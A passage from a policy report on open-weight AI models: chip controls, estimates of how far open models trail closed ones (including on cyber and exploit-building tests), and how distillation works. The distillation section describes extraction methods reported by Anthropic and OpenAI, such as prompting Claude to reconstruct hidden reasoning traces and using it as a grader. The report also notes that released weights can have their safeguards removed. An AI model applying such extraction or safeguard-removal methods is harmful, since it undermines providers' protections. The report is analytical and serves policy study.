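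Further training takes little compute compared with the original training. Feng and Bertoncini used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, to train K3 as a coding agent. Within a day, after 50 steps, K3 matched the performance that a model of about 300 billion parameters had taken several days to reach. If the run kept the equivalent of 500 H100s busy all day at 40% of peak speed, which is a guess, it would have used 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than 0.2% of the smaller estimate for K3's original training.

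Larger efforts can take much more compute. The American company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot release, using what Moonshot called "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training" in a post that Willison reproduces. For K3 itself, genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, small virtual computers for an agent to work in. That number includes evaluation as well as training, so it gives only a rough idea of how much practice went into the model. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the results of that practice and needs training compute only for further practice.

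Software is not much of an obstacle. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes free tools for running K3 and for training it further by reinforcement learning, both ready on the day Moonshot released the weights.

### What chip controls still restrict

After a release, chip controls mainly affect how much an actor can do with the model. For example, a data centre just under the November 2026 rule's threshold of about 758 H100s could run 47 copies of K3 for a Chinese company, using 16 H200s per copy. It could also do a tuning run like the one above. Training K3 from scratch would take it about a year, even at the smaller estimate.

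Forty-seven copies are plenty for a research group but very few for a consumer service. The capacity OpenAI used to serve customers in 2025 could run about 53,000 such copies. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of K3's launch because demand strained its computing capacity.

Publishing the weights helps a developer that is short of chips, because other companies can then serve the model on their own. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argues that this kind of adoption spreads a company's influence even when the company lacks the hardware to serve everyone. Outside hosting helps less when a government wants to run a model on secret material, because the government needs chips it can trust.

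Long agent runs also depend on fast memory, since the chips must read about 136 gigabytes of K3's weights to produce each token for a single user. A user's hardware summary on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page cites a test on GB300 chips that reached 370 tokens a second per user. Willison reports that somebody ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory at about 1.7 tokens a second. Writing a million tokens would take 45 minutes at the first speed and almost a week at the second. A week could be too long for an attacker trying to exploit a flaw before a repair reaches users, but it might not matter to one studying an old system that nobody maintains.

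A shortage of chips also limits reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running the model on many tasks and scoring the results. A lab with few chips can download K3 and specialise it for one kind of work, but it will struggle to repeat post-training on Moonshot's scale, and therefore to turn K3 into a stronger general model than its rivals have.

The value of chip controls therefore depends on which use of a model a government is worried about. One copy is enough to look for a way into a particular company's network, or to turn a published security patch into a working attack, as GLM 5.3 did with Firefox. Chip controls can still considerably slow uses that need thousands of copies, such as running assistants for a whole population, reading a country's communications in real time, or automating a large research programme.

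The boundary is not sharp, because extra compute also allows more attempts. An attack that succeeds once in a hundred runs needs only one copy of the model, but an actor with a hundred copies will succeed much sooner. At AISI's price for GLM-5.2, a hundred runs cost $4,600 and a thousand cost $46,000. Criminals outside the countries under controls are likely to be limited more by money than by access to chips, and these prices are too low to prevent many attacks.

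### How the hardware requirement falls

Compression reduces the memory a model needs. K3 takes 1.56 terabytes in its compressed, released form and would take 5.56 at 16 bits per parameter. Feng and Bertoncini needed four servers of B300s to run the 16-bit version but could fit the compressed one on a single server. Compression seems to reduce quality only slightly. When they compared each version's predictions with those of the 16-bit model they were training, the differences were about the same size. Moonshot had prepared K3 for compression by simulating 4-bit numbers during post-training, so a model without that preparation might lose more quality.

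Better training methods then produce smaller models with similar abilities. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) describes an open-weight model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. At 4 bits each, the parameters would take 188 gigabytes, which two H200s could hold. The model came first or second among the open-weight models compared on most tests of coding and agent work, and it beat both tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of banking tasks. It did worse on expert-level science. The comparison appears to omit K3. *K2-Horizon* reports GLM-5.2 far ahead of every other open-weight model on the physics test CritPt, but Moonshot's own results put K3 above GLM-5.2 on that test. *K2-Horizon* is therefore good evidence that strong agents are getting smaller, but it doesn't establish that K3's abilities now fit on two chips.

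Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best AI models within a year or less. The models that catch up are newer and smaller than the old frontier models, which are too large for such a card. A card with 32 gigabytes of memory holds at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits, and K3's file would fill 49 such cards.

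Epoch AI's list, which runs to late October 2026, has no newer figure for consumer hardware. If the old pattern holds, a home computer will match K3 by the summer of 2027. It may not hold for every ability, because the largest open-weight models have grown from one trillion to 2.8 trillion parameters in a year, and *K2-Horizon*'s weaker science results suggest that some abilities are harder to fit into a small model than others. A government that cares about one capability would have to test small models for it directly, since an average over many benchmarks could overstate or understate that capability.

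### Why a release is permanent

A closed model's developer can ban an account, add a filter after discovering a new kind of misuse, or withdraw the model, because requests pass through the developer's servers. As AISI points out, releasing the weights permanently gives up those options, because anyone can copy the file, remove its built-in safeguards, share it and run it on a private system that nobody else monitors.

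Deleting the original download page would achieve little once other people have the file. Companies had prepared for K3's release, and Google Cloud, for example, published instructions for running it across 16 chips as soon as the weights were out. Moonshot's licence still binds companies that can be sued, but it doesn't help anyone find a copy on a criminal's drive. Honest users also benefit from this permanence because no provider can change or discontinue their model, which AISI counts among the benefits of open weights.

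Tighter chip controls can limit how many copies of a model an actor runs this year, but they can't undo a release. The weights stay just as capable while chips get cheaper and software gets faster, so someone who saved K3 in July 2026 but couldn't run it can wait until they can.

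## How many months open-weight models trail closed ones

The open-weight lag is the time between the release of the first closed model to reach a given level of capability and the release of the first open-weight model to reach it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 reached o1-preview's level on several benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), which gives a lag of 4.3 months. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, ran their own set of tests and found R1 still 12 points short. By their count, an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, for a lag of 8.5 months.

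Most estimates from 2026 fall between three and eight months. Much of that spread comes from choices like this one.

### Looking backward and looking forward

The backward-looking gap is the time since closed models first matched today's best open-weight model. The forward-looking gap is the time open-weight models will need to match today's best closed model.

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated both the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The estimates used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI). K3's preliminary score of 155.5 was close to those of two OpenAI models from 5 February and 5 March, so the backward-looking gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April,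 had an estimated score of 161. Extending the trend in Chinese models' scores, scaling01 expected one of them to reach 161 in March 2027, which makes the forward-looking gap 11 months, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14.

If both sides improved at the same steady rate, the two gaps would be equal. The forward-looking gap was longer here because Mythos Preview was so far ahead and because the Chinese trend line rose more slowly than the American one. A government that wants to know how long it has before a new capability spreads needs the forward-looking gap, but that gap is a forecast, and nearly all published figures are backward-looking.

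The backward-looking gap also grows on days when nobody releases anything. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to measure the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the start of December. When Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed.

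### Estimates of general capability

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about seven points on its index, since January 2023. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months and eight points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In the second analysis, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for error in the scores, it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and the lag rose from four months to six when Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central score to be higher.

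Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long a human would need to do them. At the closed models' rate of progress, that lag means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

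Whether the gap is closing depends on the measure. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each era as in the one before. In the current era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. The halving is a weak pattern because it rests on three eras and there is some freedom in choosing the starting model.

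In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a straight line through the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's main index, and it reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't take this forecast too seriously, because the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of three months on a related index.

### CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro

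CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as models released two months earlier.

CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined them using item response theory, a method from educational testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. The chance that model i solves task j is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results, then rescaled the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800,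 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%.

One objection is that three tests produce most of the gap. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 or came within five percentage points of it on six of the nine benchmarks. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the other three: a set of hacking challenges, a software test called PortBench, and an abstract reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2. Because CAISI weights the five domains equally, these three benchmarks make up half of the total weight. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench or the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the challenges.

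Much of this criticism has good answers. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Three of the six benchmarks with small gaps are mathematics tests on which all four models that CAISI compared scored at least 90%, so they can't reveal much of a difference. The reason to use private questions is that they are harder to train for.

Another objection is that CAISI's set-up, though the same for every model, may suit some models better than others. CAISI ran them all in one simple agent program, with a limit of one million tokens per task on PortBench and the hacking challenges, counting input tokens at a discount. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on one coding benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of its instructions, agent program and token limits. To rule out faulty hosting, CAISI ran V4 Pro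 on chips it rented itself and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science quiz, though this is weaker evidence about long agent runs than about short answers.

CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed that model level with GPT-5.2, which had come out six months before it. The lag had apparently fallen from eight months to six, but some of the improvement probably comes from a change in tests. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on seven of the eight benchmarks used for both, and seven points higher on the eighth, a set of hacking challenges. The new assessment also left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas.

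CAISI also compares countries, with one trend line for American models and another for Chinese ones, whether open or closed. The gap between the lines is close to the open-weight lag only because the best Chinese models CAISI tested had public weights.

### Estimates of cyber capability

Estimates of the lag in cyber capabilities matter more to a government worried about cyberattacks. AISI reported in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in these capabilities, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

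The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that require a security expert. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at all levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

The seven-month figure comes from the simulated networks. On the 32-step corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even at release. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

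In CAISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which is consistent with AISI's figure of a four-month lag. Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months in a study of 291 tasks, covered by The Decoder.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimates how far GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, trails closed models. The estimate uses a cyber version of the ECI, for which Epoch AI gathered about fifteen benchmarks. These mostly measure how well a model builds exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

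In the newest result, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), UK AISI reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. UK AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July, while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

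### Why the estimates differ

Three models have had enough testing to show how much the result depends on the yardstick.

| Open-weight model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek reported | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, simulated network | more than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all domains | about 8 |
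| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all domains | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | just under 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis's main index, by scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis's progress index, by Raschka | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

Some of the variation comes from the choice of tasks. Agent work and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's main index, according to scaling01, and Kimi K3 is strong at both. Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks included nothing on cybersecurity or very long texts, and little serious mathematics. K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models on cyber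 tasks.

Even within cybersecurity, the estimated lag depends on the choice of benchmark. In Z.ai's own results, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% to Mythos 5's 83.8% on a benchmark about known software vulnerabilities, but 54.4% to 78.0% on one about building exploits. An analyst using only the first benchmark would report that the gap had closed within a few months, even though a large gap remains on the second.

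Developers can also tune a model to public benchmarks, by training it on very similar tasks or by letting test questions into the training data. A comparison across 17 benchmarks, made after V4 Pro's release, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones and 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a threshold on a benchmark and an open-weight model passing the same threshold, with thresholds usually set at every five percentage points. Across about 110 such measurements, the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and grew afterwards, on public and private benchmarks alike.

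The private results may exaggerate the gap somewhat. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse than the originals. Some of the "private" questions have also passed through the servers of closed developers, which could have helped closed models. Still, hosting faults alone are unlikely to explain a difference of about four months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects similar tuning in Kimi K3. In *Import AI 465*, he also thinks the wider gap on AISI's long attacks fits the idea that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores suggest. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but the 17-benchmark comparison also supports his view.

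A model's score also depends on its instructions, its tools and how many approaches the tester tries. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. A determined attacker might spend weeks on such adjustments and could also train the model further, because its weights are public.

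Token limits can raise or lower the estimated lag. In the Lyptus study, raising the limit from two million tokens to ten million let GPT-5.3 Codex handle tasks that take a human 10.5 hours, up from 3.1 hours. A tight limit can therefore hide a closed model's lead. If AISI had ended its corporate network test before GLM-5.2 stalled, it would have found no gap between that model and Opus 4.6. A limit in dollars would favour the open-weight models, which cost AISI far less per token. One objection to AISI's network tests is that their limit counts text the model only rereads from a cache, which makes 100 million tokens less generous than it sounds. For the short tasks, AISI checked its results with 50 million tokens per task and its full set of 96 tasks, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

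Open-weight models trail closed ones by about three or four months on popular coding and agent benchmarks. For long or unfamiliar tasks, six to eight months is a more realistic estimate. Governments mostly worry about long tasks, so the lower figures probably somewhat understate the lag that matters to them.

### Models that nobody outside the lab can use

All of these estimates date a closed model from its release or announcement, although its developer had it earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. At the announcement, Anthropic gave the model only to selected security teams, and the public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, in June.

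The right starting date depends on the question. A Chinese lab's research lag behind Anthropic should be measured from when Anthropic's model first worked. The time defenders had to repair their software before attackers could download a similar model should be measured from April, when defenders got access. The June release matters for ordinary customers, but less for attackers, because Anthropic runs safeguards on its public models. AISI and CAISI mainly test the maximum capabilities of closed models, and CAISI had the outer layer of safeguards switched off for several of them. An attacker who can't get past those safeguards may not get the same capabilities until an open-weight model has them.

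Late releases can also make the gap look smaller without any progress by open-weight developers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that some US labs have slowed releases over security risks. When K3 seemed to catch up with closed models in July, scaling01 guessed that Anthropic had already finished training Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new. Even if Mythos had finished training by mid-February, the 114 days until Fable 5's release were only about half the delay between GPT-4's training and release. This is a fair argument against attributing all of the narrowing to safety testing, though it relies on two models and a guessed date.

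Epoch AI can score only models with enough public benchmark results, so its data leave out some closed models. It says that unreleased models and tuning to public benchmarks are two reasons its estimate of the lag may be too low.

### When the frontier jumps

An average lag measures how long open-weight models took to catch up in the past, when most advances were small. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. On Epoch AI's cyber index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. AISI warned in July that its lag of four to seven months did not predict whether open-weight models would match these jumps.

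Open-weight models came close to Mythos Preview fairly soon. In late September, less than six months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also had strong capabilities for building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic is a rival of Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and favours restricting such models, so it has some interest in stressing the danger. But UK AISI's result for K3.1 Pro supports the general picture. About seven months after Mythos Preview's announcement, that open-weight model had matched Mythos 5, a later model.

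The 11-month forecast for matching Mythos Preview was for general capability, so these cyber results don't refute it. They do show that one large jump spread in roughly the usual time. The next jump may spread more slowly if it comes from a much larger training run, because labs that are short of chips should take longer to match it. If it comes from a new training method, it can spread as soon as other labs work out the method.

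### Who publishes the leading open-weight models

Most of the labs whose models determine the open-weight lag are subject to chip controls. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have released nearly all of the recent leading open-weight models. When the 17-benchmark comparison counted only Chinese open-weight models, its results hardly changed for any period since July 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 was the leading open-weight model. After testing Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies had reached the open-weight frontier.

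The lag therefore partly reflects the controls, but nobody has measured how much sooner these labs would publish equally good models if they could buy all the chips they wanted.

Epoch AI's data suggest that a shortage of compute slows these labs less than one might expect. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, under six months after GPT-5, and scored 148 on the ECI to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. Its best guess is that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability tenfold a year, and at that rate an elevenfold saving should take over a year. The estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative, and OpenAI may have used more than it needed. Moonshot may also have tuned K2.5 to the benchmarks or trained it on the outputs of stronger models.

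Having plenty of chips doesn't guarantee a leading open-weight model. Amazon, which can buy as many chips as it can afford, released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was the best American open-weight model but was 175 days behind the closed frontier. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release. American companies with stronger models mostly keep them closed. If Chinese labs stopped publishing weights and nobody else did better than Amazon, the open-weight lag on this index would grow from about three months to six.

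## How training on another model's outputs works and what it passes on

Distillation may help explain how labs short of chips stay this close to the frontier. The name comes from a 2015 technique that works on the same principle but needs information that API customers mostly don't receive.

### The 2015 method

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, then at Google, described the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to replace a large, slow model (the teacher) with a small one (the student) that needed less computing power to run. A classifier, such as a program that sorts photographs, usually learns from labels like "cat". Once trained, it gives a probability for every possible answer, and even the small probabilities are informative. If the teacher gives a photograph of a cat a 5% chance of being a leopard and almost no chance of being a lorry, a student trained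 on those probabilities can learn from that one photograph that cats look more like leopards than like lorries.

The classifier first computes a score zᵢ for each possible answer i, then converts the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature, T, is normally 1, and raising it spreads the probability more evenly. Suppose the teacher's scores are 8 for cat, 5 for leopard and 0 for lorry. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 95%, 5% and 0.03%. At a temperature of 4, they are 62%, 29% and 8%, so the student also gets a clear signal about the unlikely answers.

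Training adjusts the student to make this loss as small as possible:

L = α × T² × (−Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ) + (1 − α) × (−ln q꜀)

In the first term, pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the raised temperature T, and the term is smallest when the two agree. In the second term, q꜀ is the student's probability for the correct answer at a temperature of 1. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the terms, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with much less weight on the second. Raising T reduces the first term's effect on the student's training by a factor of about T², so the term is multiplied by T² to compensate.

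Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors when it learned from labels alone and 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its tendency to underrate 3 as an answer, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the large network's probabilities for other digits, such as an 8 that looked a little like a 3.

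### From probabilities to text

Each time a language model writes a token, it similarly calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. The 2015 method uses all of those probabilities, but an API normally returns only the chosen token, or at most the probabilities of a few leading candidates. The method also works best when teacher and student share a vocabulary, and rival companies' models usually don't.

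Labs therefore train on the text itself, and this is what Toner (2026) meant by distillation in testimony to the US Senate. The student learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, with the loss

L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer. Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for this, but the two methods are related. If the teacher picked each token at random according to its own probabilities, this loss is on average the same as the first term of the 2015 loss at a temperature of 1. The student just sees one draw from the teacher's probabilities at each position instead of all of them, so it needs more text to learn the same thing.

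Open-weight models are convenient teachers because anyone who runs one can see all its output probabilities and its complete reasoning, and no provider can close their account. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and the American institute Ai2 distilled its Olmo models from a mixture of open and closed ones. A lab without access to any closed model can still distil from an open-weight one, but that teacher will be some months behind the frontier.

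### The steps, from base model to finished student

The student starts as a base model, which has already learned language, facts and some programming from a large body of text. Distillation uses far less text. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, whereas Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. The teacher's text can teach the student to make better use of what it knows, but there is far too little of it to replace the first round of training.

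That requirement used to limit distillation to labs that could train a good base model themselves. An open-weight release removes the limit, because an actor can download a strong model and train it on the outputs of a stronger one. Chip controls then affect only the fairly modest compute needed for that training, not the base model or the teacher.

The lab next writes prompts. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, notes that a developer can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many of each kind. A single prompt can look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a typical example, in which the user tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Anthropic received variations on such prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

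The lab may collect a finished answer, a reasoning trace or, for an agent, the full record of a task, including every command and file edit. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls reasoning traces a prime target because they reflect how a model reaches its answer. Closed developers usually hide the full trace and show users a summary. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek worked around this by giving Claude a completed response and asking it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write that out step by step. This produces a plausible explanation that may differ from the reasoning that led to the response but can still be useful for training.

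The lab then filters the teacher's answers. For its own distilled models, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question, kept the correct ones and threw out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. It ended up with about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. Filtering can make the training data better than the teacher's usual work. If a teacher solves a problem 30% of the time and the lab draws eight answers, the chance that at least one is correct is 94%. But the lab has to be able to check the answers, which is easy for mathematics and much harder for legal advice.

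Labs often use a teacher model less directly. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes most distillation as rather benign. A lab has a model process and refine existing data, which uses many tokens and produces a small amount of high-quality training text.

Fine-tuning on the filtered text with the loss above gives the student a first version of the skill. Reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts usually follows. This step requires a large supply of tasks, which the teacher can also provide. Anthropic says that distillers either collect good responses to train on or have the model write tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning.

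### The teacher as a grader

A lab can also have the stronger model grade the student model's answers. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek sent Claude grading tasks with rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer), using Claude as the reward model in reinforcement learning. A reward model scores answers that no simple program can check.

GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek developed, shows how the marks affect the student. The student writes several answers to one question, and the grader gives answer i a mark rᵢ. The method then computes

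Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average mark) / (standard deviation of the marks)

and changes the student so that answers with a positive A become more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If four answers get marks of 2, 4, 4 and 6, their values of A are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training pushes the student toward the last answer and away from the first.

When the teacher is used only as a grader, the student learns from marks on its own work, not from the teacher's solutions or reasoning. A mark contains much less information than a page of reasoning, but it applies to what the student wrote, including mistakes the teacher would never make. Hiding reasoning traces doesn't prevent this use, because the lab needs only the mark. The main weakness is that the student learns whatever the grader rewards. If Claude is the grader and tends to prefer confident answers, the student becomes more confident whether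 or not it is right.

### What small students learned in 2023 and 2025

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, but tests of knowledge and programming showed that they had hardly come closer to its abilities.

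Adding more imitation data barely helped, but starting from a larger base model did. Imitation worked better when it focused on one kind of task. On a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before imitation training. Training on a broad mixture of ChatGPT's conversations lowered its score to 15%, while training instead on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test raised it to 27%, most of the way to ChatGPT's own 31%.

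DeepSeek's results in January 2025 were much better. The company fine-tuned several of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models on its 800,000 examples and did no reinforcement learning on the students. The scores below are from Epoch AI. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, MATH is a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

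| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion active | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student is about a twentieth of its size. Several things had changed since 2023. The base models were far better, because Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, while the 2023 students started from models trained on about a trillion or fewer. The teacher's outputs contained long worked solutions, and DeepSeek could check many of them. The tests also suited the method, since all three reward careful reasoning and the training data contained a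 lot of it. The 2023 paper's advice to find a better base model has held up well, but it was too pessimistic about imitation.

### Full reasoning traces against summaries

If the trace is what makes a teacher valuable, a student that sees only summaries should learn less. OpenAI tested this and published the experiment in November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the design and scores in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

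The teacher was a model in the same class as GPT-6 Astra, working on programming and defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries that ordinary users can see and the other on the full traces. It then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. OpenAI scored the students on two cyber tests, allowing up to about 520,000 tokens of reasoning and other output.

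| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Full traces helped on both tests, but the light reinforcement learning helped more. On SEC-bench Pro it raised the summary-trained student's score by 29 points, while the two students' final scores differed by only 8. When OpenAI limited the finished students to about 16,000 tokens, the order reversed, and the summary-trained student scored 18.0% on ExploitBench while the student trained on full traces scored 13.6%. This is likely because full traces teach a student to think at length, which lowers its score when it runs out of tokens.

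OpenAI concludes that protecting traces limits the transfer of capability. The figures support that, with some reservations. OpenAI has a commercial reason to hide its traces, the experiment used a single starting model, and the company says it is still testing other students and training methods. The comparison also can't show how much of the summary-trained student's capability came from its teacher, because it didn't include a student given the same reinforcement learning but no teacher data.

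Anthropic reportedly found a difference of similar size in October 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software. Its student trained on full traces scored 80.4%, against 71.8% for one trained on summaries. If those figures are right, the advantage of full traces extends beyond cybersecurity, though a student trained on summaries can still program very well.

### What a student has to learn for itself

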